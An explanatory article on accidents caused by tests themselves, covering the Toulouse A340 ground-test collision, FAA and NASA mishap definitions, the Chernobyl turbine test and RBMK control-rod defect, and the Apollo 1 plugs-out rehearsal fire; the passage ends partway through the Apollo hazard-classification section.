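# Accidents caused by the tests meant to validate systems

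## What is a test accident?

On 15 November 2007, technicians at Toulouse-Blagnac airport in France were testing a new Airbus A340-600 before its delivery to the airline Etihad. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *L'accident de l'A340 d'Etihad à Toulouse dû à une erreur humaine* (2008), they ran the engines at high thrust to thin the oil, so that a suspected leak would show. They had put no chocks under the wheels. French investigators found that they also ran all four engines at once, with thrust close to the limit of what the parking brake could hold (probable cause reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives). The aircraft began to roll. The technician at the controls concentrated on the brakes and did not think of reducing thrust. The crew tried to steer clear, which made the brakes less effective, FlightGlobal reported. Thirteen seconds after it began to move, the aircraft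 hit a blast wall. The collision destroyed it and injured all nine people aboard, four seriously.

A test accident is unintended harm that people cause by carrying out or preparing a test. The system under test may be an aircraft, a reactor, a chemical plant or an AI model. Many tests are trials, in which someone carries out all or part of a plan to learn whether it works. A test lasts until the system is back in its ordinary state, so harm from a valve that someone forgot to reopen counts too. The best-known cases are the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, during a turbine test, and the 1967 fire that killed three astronauts during the Apollo 1 launch rehearsal. Lists of such accidents usually include the 1961 explosion of SL-1, a small American reactor.

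Safety agencies mostly speak of "mishaps", but they define the word differently. The Air Force Safety Center's *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024) compares several of their definitions. For the US Defense Department and the space agency NASA, a mishap is an unplanned event that does harm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American rocket launches, now uses the word "unplanned" only for damage to the operator's own vehicle and other property tied to the launch. A death, a serious injury or substantial damage to a stranger's property is a mishap even if the event that caused it was planned. This seems right, because a company can choose to lose its own rocket but has no right to make that choice about other people's property.

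Some test accidents fall outside official definitions of an accident. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines an aircraft accident as occurring only after someone has boarded "with the intention of flight". Nobody boarded at Toulouse in order to fly, so the destruction of the airliner would apparently not qualify. Anyone who counted test accidents from such records would probably count too few.

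### What does not count

To learn how much a structure can bear, engineers often deliberately load it until it fails. Under NASA's *Mishap and Incident Investigation* (2018), a rule for staff of the Johnson Space Center, the failure of a test object was not a mishap if people expected the test to cause it, but an injury to a test subject still was.

The fuller version, in agency-wide rules that NASA (2006) has since replaced, attached three conditions. Before the test, someone with the authority to accept the loss had to document the likely kind of damage and sign for it. The facility and the test equipment had to work properly, unless they were themselves being tested. And the test had to cause no injuries, no damage to other people's property, and no hazardous debris beyond the test area. Brakes scorched in a maximum braking test could qualify, but normally not if they were scorched because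 a technician had set up the test wrongly. The injuries alone would have disqualified the Toulouse collision.

American launch law contains a similar exception. Under the text in the eCFR, an operator tells the FAA in advance the purpose of a test, its limits, the outcomes it expects and how uncertain it is about them. On the ninth test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket, on 27 May 2025, both stages broke up. Wall (2025) reported in *FAA requires SpaceX to investigate Starship Flight 9 mishap* that the FAA treated the loss of the booster as approved test damage and the loss of the upper stage as a mishap. SpaceX had obtained exceptions the previous November for certain failures of both stages, but they did not cover the outright loss of the upper stage, according to FLYING's *FAA Grounds SpaceX Starship After Latest Mishap*.

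By listing possible failures beforehand, an operator can partly define away accidents to its own hardware, if the FAA agrees, but it cannot do so for harm to third parties, meaning people whom a test may harm although they took no part in the decision to run it. When Starship broke apart on its seventh test flight, in January 2025, the FAA activated a debris response area, which it does only when debris falls outside the approved hazard zone. FLYING's *As SpaceX Continues Starship Investigation, FAA Authorizes Return to Flight* describes passenger jets of several airlines diverting or circling as a result. No prior agreement between SpaceX and the FAA could have made debris outside the zone count as planned damage. The FAA's rulings are not always easy for outsiders to follow. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* noted that,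 after another Starship test flight in May 2026, the FAA ordered an investigation without specifying which part of the licence the booster's performance had violated.

A test can also do harm by giving the wrong answer, but that is a different problem. IChemE's *Checks and Inspections*, a November 1981 safety newsletter from the chemical company ICI, gives an example. Before sending a road tanker for repair, staff asked a laboratory to check the air inside it for leftover petroleum gas. The laboratory usually tested such tankers for oxygen, assumed the staff wanted the same test, and reported by telephone that it had detected none. The process operator took this to mean no gas and sent the tanker to the garage, which ran its own check and found more than a ton of gas still in the tank. If the gas had ignited during the repair, the false result would have been one cause of the explosion, but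 taking the sample hurt nobody. Pipeline tests can also give wrong answers. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Hydrostatic Testing Mistakes Can Undermine Pipeline Integrity Verification* describes inspectors who accept a pressure chart because it looks stable, without relating it to changes in temperature. If a weak pipe passes this way, the damage happens later, when the pipe is in service.

The distinction matters because the remedies can conflict. Lowering the pressure makes a pressure test safer to run but may make it worse at finding weak pipes.

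An accident can also coincide with a test without being caused by it. If lightning strikes a rocket stage on the morning of an engine test, the damage is a test accident only if it would have been avoided had nobody planned a test. If the crew had disconnected the stage's lightning protection to make room for test cables, for example, the test would be part of the cause. NASA's 2006 rules treated bad weather similarly. They exempted storm damage only where the storm was the proximate cause, and an event to which the storm merely contributed could still be a mishap. It is often hard to decide whether a test contributed, because the answer depends on what a system would have done in circumstances that never arose. This is hardest for Chernobyl, where operators inadvertently created the dangerous conditions while preparing for the test, according to the Soviet account summarised in the IAEA's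 *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

### How the test becomes the dangerous act

Sometimes the test set-up creates a hazard that normal use lacks. The set-up is the state of the system, its safeguards and its surroundings during the test. A safeguard is a device, rule or person meant to prevent or limit harm. Suppose a driver hears a faint rattle and runs the car in a closed garage, where it is quiet enough to listen. The engine behaves as it does on the road, but carbon monoxide builds up in the garage instead of blowing away. Some tests need the extra hazard. In one common kind of pressure test, engineers take a vessel above its design pressure, because a vessel that holds at the higher pressure has some margin at the lower one.

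In other cases the set-up adds nothing, because the test is the real action on the real system. For example, a shopkeeper tests new mailing software by sending the message "Closing down, everything free today" with the full customer list selected. The software works, and customers who don't know it was a test queue outside the shop the next morning. Test flights are somewhat similar. Starship's seventh flight was an experiment for SpaceX, but it forced airliners carrying ordinary passengers to circle.

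The risk may also lie in preparing for the test or in restoring the system afterwards. Suppose a householder shuts off the gas at the meter to see whether the boiler reports the fault correctly. The boiler shows the right error code, and leaving it without fuel is harmless. But shutting off the gas also puts out the flame under a pan simmering on an old cooker. When the householder turns the gas back on ten minutes later, the open burner starts filling the kitchen with gas.

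An accident can fit more than one of these descriptions. At Toulouse, the missing chocks were a failure of preparation, but they became dangerous only in combination with more thrust than a parked airliner normally has to withstand.

### Why people expect a test to be safe

Tests meant to reduce risk can themselves cause accidents, though people easily assume that testing is low in risk. *Test of Pressure Equipment*, from the French government's accident database ARIA, notes that checks on pressure equipment look simple and are meant to prevent accidents, but have caused them on a number of occasions. The danger and the benefit of a test often fall on different people at different times. For example, a pressure vessel that fails during a test can injure the people standing nearby, while the test's benefit goes to those who work near a sound vessel over the next twenty years.

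The ICI newsletter describes a small case of the mistake. Two men had changed a chlorine cylinder and opened the valves to check the lines for leaks. They expected none, so they wore no breathing apparatus. The lines did leak, and the chlorine affected both men. The newsletter's author pointed out that if the men were sure the lines were sound, they had no need to test them, and if they were not sure, they needed the apparatus. More generally, a test is informative only if its outcome is uncertain, and when one possible outcome is dangerous, that uncertainty is also a reason to take precautions.

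People may also tolerate an unusual arrangement more easily in a test because it is temporary. A shorter exposure carries less risk if all else is equal, but the test set-up may itself make an accident more likely. If it makes one a thousand times as likely per minute as in normal operation, ten minutes of testing carry about as much risk as a week of continuous normal operation. Short jobs may also get less supervision. The French investigators blamed the Toulouse collision partly on the lack of any system for detecting when ground tests drifted from procedure, at a time of industrial pressure.

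Finally, engineers learn to regard failure as information. In its 2006 rules, NASA defended aggressive testing, arguing that the knowledge gained from broken hardware improves the next design. The Space Review reported that after the loss of Starship's ninth flight, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote of a "Lot of good data to review". This attitude is sound for hardware that the tester owns and can replace, but it gives no reason to accept injuries, because engineers learn the same thing from a bursting vessel whether or not somebody is standing beside it. A run of successes can also mislead engineers. According to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*, a Senate committee concluded that years of safe testing had led to overconfidence before the Apollo 1 fire.

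### Some reactor terms

Understanding the reactor accidents at Chernobyl and SL-1 takes a little physics. In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases heat and two or three more neutrons. Some of these split more nuclei, and the process repeats in a chain reaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page on *Criticality* (2007) defines a reactor as critical when the neutrons released by fission exactly balance those the core absorbs or loses. This is the normal condition of a reactor running at steady power.

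Reactivity measures how far the reactor is from that balance. Power holds steady when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive, and falls when it is negative. Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, which contain neutron absorbers such as boron or cadmium. Normally, pulling a rod out of the core raises reactivity and pushing it in lowers it.

Fission releases nearly all its neutrons instantly, but somewhat under 1% emerge later, typically after several seconds. An ordinary reactor needs these delayed neutrons to sustain its chain reaction, and the delay keeps changes in power slow enough to control. A reactor is prompt critical when the chain reaction can sustain itself without them, as Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary* explains in connection with SL-1. Power can then multiply many times in a fraction of a second.

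A scram is a sudden reactor shutdown, usually done by rapidly inserting the control rods. The rods take time to move into place, so a scram that starts after the reactor is prompt critical may come too late.

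## What happened in the Chernobyl turbine test, and did the test cause the explosion?

The reactor that exploded was Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. It was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and water boils in more than 1,600 vertical tubes that hold the fuel. At full power it produced 3,200 megawatts (MW) of heat, about a third of which became electricity. On the night of 25–26 April 1986, its operators were shutting it down for maintenance and used the shutdown to test one of its two turbines.

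The International Atomic Energy Agency published two accounts of the accident by its advisory group INSAG, which differ over who was to blame. The first, *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna that August. The second, INSAG-7 (1992), corrected many of the group's earlier statements and reprinted a 1991 report by a Soviet state commission under N. A. Shteynberg. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who wrote the test programme and supervised the test, gave his own account in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* in 1991 and replied to INSAG-7 there in 1995. He had reason to blame the designers, because he suffered burns and a heavy radiation dose that night and later spent nearly four years in prison. But the Shteynberg commission agreed with much of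 what he wrote about the instruments and the rules.

### What the test was for

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its pumps need electricity even if the plant loses its grid connection. Diesel generators can supply power, but they take time to start. The RBMK's chief designer proposed using the turbine to supply power until they did. A heavy turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops, and its generator can keep producing current as it slows down.

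The safety case relied on power from the coasting turbine for the worst accident the designers had considered, in which a large coolant pipe breaks and the plant loses outside power at the same moment. The turbine's generator would then have run the feedwater pumps for one of the three fast-acting parts of the emergency cooling system. According to INSAG-1, the generator had to supply power for 40 to 50 seconds.

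No earlier test had shown that the turbine generator could supply enough power as it slowed down. In 1982 engineers tried this at Unit 3 and found that the generator could not deliver the required current for long enough. They modified its voltage regulation system and tried again in 1984 and 1985, without success. Unit 4 had gone into commercial operation in December 1983 without passing such a test, which the Shteynberg commission thought it should have done first. The April 1986 test was the fourth attempt.

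The engineers used the main circulating pumps, which push cooling water through the core, to draw current from the generator during the test. In 1982 and 1984 they connected one pump on each side of the reactor, and in 1985 and 1986 they connected two on each side. In those later tests, the pumps used as the electrical load supplied half of the running reactor's cooling flow.

The people involved treated the test as electrical work. Electrical specialists initiated it and supplied the procedure, presuming that it would not affect nuclear safety. According to INSAG-1, plant staff let it go ahead without formal approval from the station's safety group. The Shteynberg commission thought it was wrong to classify the test as electrical, because the programme changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with protective systems. The commission believed the designers, the scientific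 managers and the regulator should all have approved the programme. However, the regulations then in force did not require the plant's managers to ask any of them.

It is uncertain whether a review by the designers would have caught the danger. Some of them knew about a fault in the control rods, described below, but the commission could find no calculations or measurements of how steam affected the reactor below half power, where the test was to take place. The commission did not object to the idea of the programme. It thought the real failing of the people who wrote it was that they did not know how an RBMK would behave under the conditions they planned.

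### The night of 25–26 April

Operators began lowering the power at 01:06 on 25 April. By early afternoon the reactor was at half power, and at 13:05 they disconnected one of the two turbines. At 14:00 they shut off the emergency cooling system, as the programme prescribed, so that it would not accidentally flood the circuit with water. Then the controller of the Kiev grid asked them to postpone the test and keep generating electricity because, according to Dyatlov, another power station was late in starting up. The reactor stayed at half power for nine more hours.

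The delay seems to have harmed the reactor less than one might expect. The reserve of control rods, an important safety margin, had fallen to 13.2 rods that morning according to the plant computer, but it was back up to 26 when the operators resumed reducing power at 23:10. However, the delay meant that the night shift, which took over at midnight, would have to run the test.

The test programme called for a reactor power of about 700 MW. At 00:28, with the reactor at about 500 MW, the operator switched from one automatic control system to another, and the power collapsed to 30 MW. The advisory group at first blamed operator error, but in INSAG-7 it accepted that the cause was unknown and that the equipment might have malfunctioned.

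The staff pulled control rods out to bring the power back up, and by about 01:00 it had settled at 200 MW, roughly 6% of full power. Dyatlov decided to run the test there. The group believed that the state of the core prevented the operators from getting back to 700 MW. In his 1995 reply, Dyatlov insisted that they could have done so, but that 200 MW was enough. He wrote that he had chosen 700 MW only because he had expected to check the main safety valves first, and they needed a lot of steam.

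At 01:03 and 01:07 the operators started two extra circulating pumps, bringing the total to eight. Four ran on power from the grid and would keep water moving while the other four slowed down with the turbine. At 01:22:30 the monitoring system recorded the state of the reactor on magnetic tape. Engineers at another plant analysed the tape after the accident and calculated that the reactivity reserve had been equal to 8 control rods, when the rules required the operators to shut the reactor down if it fell to 15.

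The test started at 01:23:04, when the operators cut off steam to the turbine. For the next 36 seconds the instruments showed nothing that called for action. At 01:23:40 the engineer at the reactor controls pressed the shutdown button, AZ-5, which sends the control rods into the core. At 01:23:43 alarms came on for high power and for power rising too fast, and the reactor had passed 530 MW. By 01:23:49 a signal showed rising pressure in the space around the core, which meant that fuel tubes had burst. The operating log for 01:24 records severe shocks and control rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

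At least two explosions wrecked the reactor and the building around it. By the time the group wrote INSAG-1 in September, 31 plant workers and emergency responders had died and the authorities had evacuated 135,000 people.

### Why pushing the rods in could raise the power

A scram is supposed to end the chain reaction, but four features of the RBMK together meant that this one could accelerate it instead.

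The water in an RBMK cools the fuel but also absorbs some neutrons. The chain reaction does not need the water, because it is mainly the graphite that slows neutrons down. When water boils, bubbles of steam (called voids) replace it and absorb far fewer neutrons, which leaves more of them to split uranium. Reactivity rises, the power goes up, and more water boils. The void coefficient, which is the change in reactivity divided by the change in the share of the coolant that is steam, was positive in this reactor.

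Fuel also absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, which counteracts this effect. That was enough to keep the reactor stable overall at full power, but according to INSAG-1 it was not enough below about 20% of full power. A given increase in heat produces a much larger extra volume of steam at low power. Unit 4 was at 6%, well inside the unstable range.

The designers had also underestimated the effect of losing the water. They had calculated that if it all turned to steam, reactivity would first rise by twice the delayed neutron fraction (the gap in reactivity between a critical reactor and a prompt critical one), then fall below zero, shutting the reactor down. The Shteynberg commission reported that later calculations put the rise at about five times that fraction, with no fall afterwards. Ageing fuel made the effect worse. A new RBMK core contained about 240 fixed absorbers, which operators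 removed as the fuel burned up. Unit 4 had one left, Dyatlov wrote, and three-quarters of its fuel dated from the first load.

Fission produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, a very strong absorber of neutrons. At steady power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. If the power drops, the iodine already in the core keeps decaying into xenon, but there are fewer neutrons to remove it. The xenon builds up and suppresses the reaction, and operators have to withdraw control rods to keep the reactor running. The collapse to 30 MW set off a new round of this xenon poisoning. The xenon was densest in the middle of the seven-metre-high core, so the chain reactions in the top and bottom halves went on almost independently.

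RBMK operators tracked the rod reserve, the amount of absorbing power still inside the core, measured in standard control rods. A reserve of 15 meant that withdrawing everything would add as much reactivity as 15 standard rods suppress. Operators thought of the reserve as a margin for keeping power evenly spread through a very large core. Neither the operating rules nor the design documents explained that the emergency shutdown also depended on it.

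The reserve was also hard to check. According to INSAG-7, the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to process its measurements. It had no alarm. In 1986 the group believed that the operator had read a printout showing that the reserve was too low and ignored it. The Shteynberg commission found that nobody in the control room had the figure, because it was calculated from the tape only after the accident.

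Each control rod had an absorber section with a 4.5-metre length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below it. When the absorber was raised, the displacer kept out water that would have absorbed neutrons. But the displacer was shorter than the core, so when the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it.

When such a rod starts to descend, the absorber enters the top of the core and reduces reactivity there. At the bottom, the graphite pushes out the last 1.25 metres of water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rises there. The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second, so this phase lasted about three of the 18 seconds that full insertion took.

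If only a few rods are fully raised, the others make up for this. On 26 April almost all of them were fully raised, so nearly every rod was pushing water out of the bottom of the core at the same moment. Calculations made after the accident, and quoted by the Shteynberg commission, show how much depended on the reserve:

| Reserve when the operator presses the button | Effect of the rods on reactivity |
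|---|---|
| About 30 rods | A strong reduction |
| About 15 rods | A reduction of less than one delayed neutron fraction in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | An increase throughout the first eight seconds |

Unit 4 had a reactivity margin equivalent to about eight control rods. According to the commission's reconstruction, power rose sharply in the lower part of the core, and water there that was already close to boiling turned to steam, which added more reactivity. In one set of calculations, total power multiplied by 31 or 64 within six and a half seconds, depending on small differences in its initial distribution. Fuel broke up and burst the tubes that held it. The space around the core could withstand the steam from about two broken tubes. More than that broke, and the pressure lifted the massive cover plate, tore the remaining tubes and jammed the control rods halfway down. With the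 cooling circuit open, the rest of the water flashed to steam, adding the full reactivity that came from steam replacing water (the void effect).

Parts of this explanation are still inferred. The institute that designed the RBMK ran similar calculations and found the same shift of power to the bottom of the core, but the shift was too small to damage the fuel. The institute therefore suspected a further trigger, such as failing pumps. The commission was not convinced, because the institute's model was very sensitive to its starting values and nobody had produced evidence of another trigger. INSAG-7 says that it is not certain what started the runaway, but that the insertion of the rods was probably decisive.

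The rod defect that destroyed Chernobyl Unit 4 in 1986 had already appeared in late 1983, when engineers saw rods add reactivity during start-up experiments on that reactor and at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. That December, the Kurchatov Institute, responsible for the reactor's physics, warned in writing that a shutdown might raise reactivity. The chief designer told the plants that he intended to limit the number of fully raised rods to 150 out of 211, but nobody imposed the limit, and the matter was apparently forgotten. The limit might not have been enough anyway, since it would still have permitted a reserve of only three to five rods.

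### How the blame shifted

In Vienna, the Soviet delegation attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. It did not mention that the control rods could add reactivity. The advisory group found the explanation plausible, did not look for another, and concluded in INSAG-1 that the root cause lay in the "human element".

By 1992 it was clear that several of the reported violations had not broken any rule. In 1986 the group had written that safety procedures forbade continuous operation below 700 MW, based on what Soviet experts had told it orally. No such rule existed, although the group thought there should have been one. No document forbade running eight pumps at once either, though the flow through some of them was above the permitted rate. The group also changed its mind about the safeguards that the operators had reportedly switched off.

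| Safeguard | What the group wrote in INSAG-1 | What it concluded in INSAG-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling system | Operators isolated it and left it off during the delay | The chief engineer had authorised this. It did not affect how the accident began or developed, but leaving it off for some 11 hours at half power showed a poor attitude to safety |
| Automatic shutdown when both turbines stop | Operators blocked it so that they could repeat the test if necessary | Procedures required them to block it at such low power. If it had worked, it might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
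| Automatic shutdown on low water in the steam drums, where steam separates from water | Operators switched it off | They did not. They failed to reset it to the stricter of two levels, which broke a rule but would not have affected the accident |
| Protection against low steam pressure | Operators switched it off | The group cited the Shteynberg commission, which did not blame the staff. They had lowered a setting, as the rules allowed, on a device that protects the turbine, and the commission thought this had no effect |

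The automatic shutdown on loss of both turbines is the most instructive of these. In 1986 the group wrote that "This trip would have saved the reactor," but it did not know then that the shutdown system was defective. The signal would have sent the same rods into the same core at 01:23:04 instead of 01:23:40.

One important violation did stand. The reserve of rods was far below the minimum, which increased the void coefficient and left the rods where they would do harm. INSAG-7 says the operators probably did not know how large the reserve was. It adds that even perfectly designed rods would have been slow to stop a power surge from that position.

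The group still criticized the operators, although it now put more emphasis on the reactor's design. It condemned them most strongly for changing the test on the spot when they knew that the reactor was in a very different condition from the one planned. When they could not restore the intended power, it said, they "did not stop and think". It argued that if a test procedure stops working, the test should be halted until someone has properly evaluated the change.

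The group also traced the accident to a lack of "safety culture", its term for an organisation's habit of putting safety first, both at the plant and among those who designed, built and regulated Soviet reactors. Experts had identified serious weaknesses in the RBMK after an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975, but Chernobyl's operators never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident. The Soviet nuclear regulator was only three years old when the Chernobyl accident happened, and it belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and sold the electricity.

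Dyatlov thought INSAG-7 was still unfair. In his 1995 reply, he asked how operators should have compensated for design errors they did not know about. This is a strong defence of the individuals, especially as some of them died, but a weaker defence of the decision to continue the test. A rule that a test must stop when conditions depart from the plan is useful mainly against dangers that nobody in the room understands. Even without knowing about the displacers, the staff could see that power was at less than a third of the planned level after a collapse they could not explain.

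### Did the coasting turbine matter?

Dyatlov claimed that the turbine experiment had no bearing on the explosion. He wrote that the reactor would still have exploded if someone had cancelled the experiment at the last moment.

The Shteynberg commission found no increase in power before the operators pressed the shutdown button. It called the reactivity added by the slowing pumps negligible, and Soviet and American calculations supported this. Four of the eight pumps slowed with the turbine, but total flow fell by only 10 to 15% over 35 seconds, and the automatic controller compensated by moving its rods a short distance. INSAG-1 had given a different explanation, in which the reduced flow let more water boil in the core and the extra steam raised the power through the void coefficient. It put the start of the rise at about 01:23:30, ten seconds before the button was pressed, but that part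 of its timeline came from a Soviet computer model, and the recorded data do not support it.

Dyatlov put the reactivity added by the coasting turbine at about 0.024%, and said the core would gain 2.5 to 3% if it lost all its water. By his figures, the turbine added roughly one-hundredth of what the steam could eventually add.

In the body of INSAG-7, the group was less willing to rule out the turbine as a cause. It held that the falling flow caused an initial rise in reactivity that was "at least in part the cause of the accident". The recorded data, which the group reprinted in the same volume, fit Dyatlov's view better. The controller had compensated for the small rise in reactivity, although such a rise can still matter in an unstable system.

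The extra pumps are a more plausible cause. With eight pumps running at such low power, the water entered the core only about 3°C below its boiling point, so a slight rise in power could produce a lot of new steam low in the core. The group considered this dangerous enough to have caused an accident by itself. Dyatlov replied that faster flow also raises the inlet pressure, and with it the boiling point, so the water that night boiled only near the very top. The commission attributed the condition mainly to the low power and suspected that the extra flow, if anything, hindered the runaway. It wanted more analysis, and these accounts leave the question open.

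Whether the test caused the explosion depends largely on why the engineer pressed AZ-5, the emergency shutdown button. If he was reacting to a surge, something had already gone wrong during the test. The Shteynberg commission could not establish his reason. Dyatlov, who was standing about ten metres away, remembered a quiet control room in which the shift foreman told the operator to shut down because the work was done. According to Dyatlov's 1991 article, the plan had been to press AZ-5 at the moment the steam stopped, and the foreman gave the order 36 seconds late. In 1986, however, the group had understood that the staff deliberately kept the reactor running in case they had to repeat the test. Dyatlov was not a neutral witness, but the absence of any warning signal before 01:23:40 supports his account.

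Dyatlov is less convincing when he plays down the missing rods. The operators had let the reserve fall from the permitted 15 rods to 8, so in his words they had seven rods on their conscience. He calculated that these seven added only 0.14 percentage points to a void effect that was already 2.5 to 3%. That is a fair estimate of their effect through steam, but the missing rods did most of their damage through the shutdown system. With a reserve of 7 instead of 15, the shutdown rods increased reactivity for eight seconds instead of slowly reducing it. Dyatlov would answer that no sane design makes a shutdown depend on such a number, and that 15 rods did not guarantee safety either. Both points are true, but they concern who was to blame, and the reserve could still have determined whether the reactor survived that night.

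### What the test contributed and what the design contributed

The test put the reactor into a state in which a shutdown could destroy it. Unit 4 was going out of service anyway. By Dyatlov's account, at midnight the staff only had to take the load off the second turbine, measure its vibrations and run the coasting test. The reactor was then at 760 MW with a reserve of 24 rods, and judging by later calculations, a shutdown then would probably have worked. The reactor ran for another 83 minutes only so that staff could take the vibration measurements and run the test.

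An ordinary planned shutdown also involved low power. The procedure told operators to reduce the reactor to 160 MW, after which they could press the same shutdown button. The test added a wait before that step. In an ordinary shutdown, a collapse to 30 MW would have nearly completed the process. For the test, the staff had to raise the power again and then hold it at a low level, withdrawing rods to keep the reactor running while xenon accumulated. They pressed the button 55 minutes after the collapse. The Shteynberg commission suspected that from about 00:30, soon after the power fell, any use of the emergency protection would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this.

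The test also gave the staff a reason to continue. Three earlier attempts had failed, the grid had already delayed them by most of a day, and the reactor was about to shut down for maintenance, so giving up would have meant waiting for another opportunity. INSAG-1 describes an urge to conduct the test and overconfidence at a unit that had been the most successful of its type. The commission described a long-standing habit of reaching the set goal no matter what, which Soviet plants encouraged by rewarding staff for meeting production plans.

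The reactor's design is why the mistakes made in the test caused an explosion. In a reactor that met the Soviet Union's own safety rules, the same mistakes would at worst have led to an unplanned shutdown and a fifth attempt at the test. At Chernobyl, the control rods could add reactivity, the void coefficient was large and positive, a shutdown took 18 seconds, and the operators had no alarm to signal that their margin had gone.

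The explosion could also have happened without a test. The commission described how an RBMK at full power, with a permitted reserve of 26 rods, might automatically reduce power after a fault. About an hour later, xenon could have brought the reserve below 15, and any shutdown might then have repeated the events of 26 April. Dyatlov recalled that operators had sometimes seen unexplained signals of high power just after a scram and had dismissed them as false. He came to believe that the surges were real and that other RBMKs had come close to the same accident.

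The RBMK's design made it possible for a shutdown to destroy the reactor, and the test largely explains why that happened that night. Dyatlov went too far in calling the design "the sole reason" for the accident, because the same design had run for years without exploding. Chernobyl was a test accident if the term includes harm caused by preparing for a test, though the turbine's 36 seconds of coasting were probably the least dangerous part of the test.

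## Why was the Apollo 1 launch rehearsal not treated as dangerous?

At Chernobyl, the staff classed a test as electrical work and so left out people who might have recognised a nuclear danger. NASA had made a similar mistake 19 years earlier. On 27 January 1967, 25 days before the planned launch of its first crewed Apollo flight, it rehearsed the launch at Cape Kennedy in Florida. Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee lay in the command module, the cabin near the top of the rocket, while engineers worked through the countdown. The rocket held no fuel, and neither NASA nor North American Aviation, the contractor that built the spacecraft, classed the rehearsal as hazardous. Early that evening a fire in the cabin killed all three men.

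### The plugs-out test

On the launch pad, a spacecraft gets power and other support through umbilicals, which are cables and hoses that disconnect at launch. Engineers had just finished a simulated mission with the umbilicals attached. In the "plugs-out" test, they planned to disconnect the umbilicals, check that the spacecraft and rocket still worked together, and make sure that disconnecting them caused no electrical interference.

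Engineers had removed the hazards they recognised. According to NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* (Apollo 204 was the mission's official number), they left the spacecraft's own consumable supplies off, partly to avoid hazards. They also interrupted the circuits to its explosive devices and fitted plugs so that nothing could fire. But they closed the hatch with the crew inside and filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above the outside air pressure.

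The radio and intercom links worked badly all afternoon. Engineers stopped the countdown ten minutes before the simulated launch and were still trying to fix the links when the fire started. People in three places were changing communication settings independently, so the test conductor was unsure how the crew's switches were set.

### The fire

In NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the board put a momentary power failure at 6:30:55 p.m. local time. The rest followed quickly:

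| Time after the power failure | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | An astronaut, probably Chaffee, reports a fire |
| 24 seconds | The pressure of the hot gas bursts the cabin |
| About 5 minutes | Workers have all the hatches open |
| 8 to 9 minutes | The first firemen arrive |
| 12 minutes or more | The first doctors arrive |

The board never determined what ignited the fire, but it thought the most likely source was an electrical arc near the floor on the left side of the cabin, where wiring ran beside the equipment that controlled the crew's air supply. The crew died of asphyxia from toxic gases, and burns contributed to their deaths. Doctors concluded from the autopsies that the astronauts had lost consciousness quickly.

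### Five times the oxygen in air

Air at sea level has a pressure of about 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi). Oxygen makes up 21% of it and so contributes about 3.1 psi. The Apollo cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 psi, by the board's figure, which is 5.4 times the oxygen pressure in air. Materials catch fire more easily in such an atmosphere and burn much faster. It also lacks the nitrogen that absorbs some of a fire's heat in air.

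The cabin would have held far less oxygen in orbit than it did on the launch pad, so a fire on the ground would have more oxygen to burn with than a fire in space. When engineers simulated high altitude in a vacuum chamber that December, they kept the cabin at about 5.5 psi. At that pressure, it held 1.8 times as much oxygen as ordinary air, but only a third of what it held on the pad.

The cabin was kept slightly above the outside pressure on the ground because it was built to hold gas in against a vacuum. With 5.5 psi inside and 14.7 psi outside, the atmosphere would have pressed inward on every square inch with more than 9 pounds of force, and air would have seeped in through any leak. The real flight would have started at the same high pressure, and the cabin would have vented gas as the rocket climbed.

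Pressurizing the cabin to 16.7 psi did not require pure oxygen. Ordinary air at that pressure would have contained only 3.5 psi of oxygen. Pure oxygen made sense in space because air at 5.5 psi contains too little oxygen to breathe comfortably, and a mixture of two gases needs extra equipment to measure and control it. On the ground, the cabin could have been filled with air while the astronauts breathed oxygen through their suits.

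### How the oxygen got into the test

Early plans for the test did not call for a sealed cabin full of oxygen. According to the test procedures panel's section of NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board*, planners decided in late September 1966 that a backup crew would fly the simulated mission with the hatch open and air supplied from the ground. Grissom's crew would board afterwards, with the hatch closed, to practise an emergency escape.

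Grissom's crew had wanted the hatch closed during the simulated mission, as it would be on launch day. A piece of test equipment for the landing system would have got in the way of the hatch, so on 31 October the planners agreed to leave that equipment out. That decision allowed the crew to do the whole rehearsal themselves under launch-day conditions, and led to the closed hatch and the use of oxygen.

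The panel called this a significant change in how NASA approached the test, but found that it came early enough for engineers to write it into the procedure. The engineers apparently did not reconsider the danger at the same time. The only safety review in the panel's chronology concerned electrical hazards. The contractor's safety staff received the draft for that review on 26 September, five weeks before the planners decided to use oxygen.

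None of the stated purposes of the test required an oxygen-filled cabin. Engineers wanted to know whether the spacecraft and rocket worked together, whether disconnecting the umbilicals caused interference, and whether the crew could get out unaided. They also had unfinished checks that required astronauts in pressure suits. For instance, crew members had complained of smarting eyes during the vacuum chamber test, and their radio was unintelligible when they wore the suits. These were reasons to have a crew aboard, but filling the cabin with oxygen mainly made the test more realistic.

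### What counted as hazardous

Kennedy Space Center's safety office and the Air Force had to approve the written procedure for any hazardous test. The contractor was responsible for submitting it. In a memo written 17 days after the fire, the head of the safety office gave examples of the operations that counted:

- loading propellants
- pressure testing
- work with explosive devices
- work with radioactive or toxic materials
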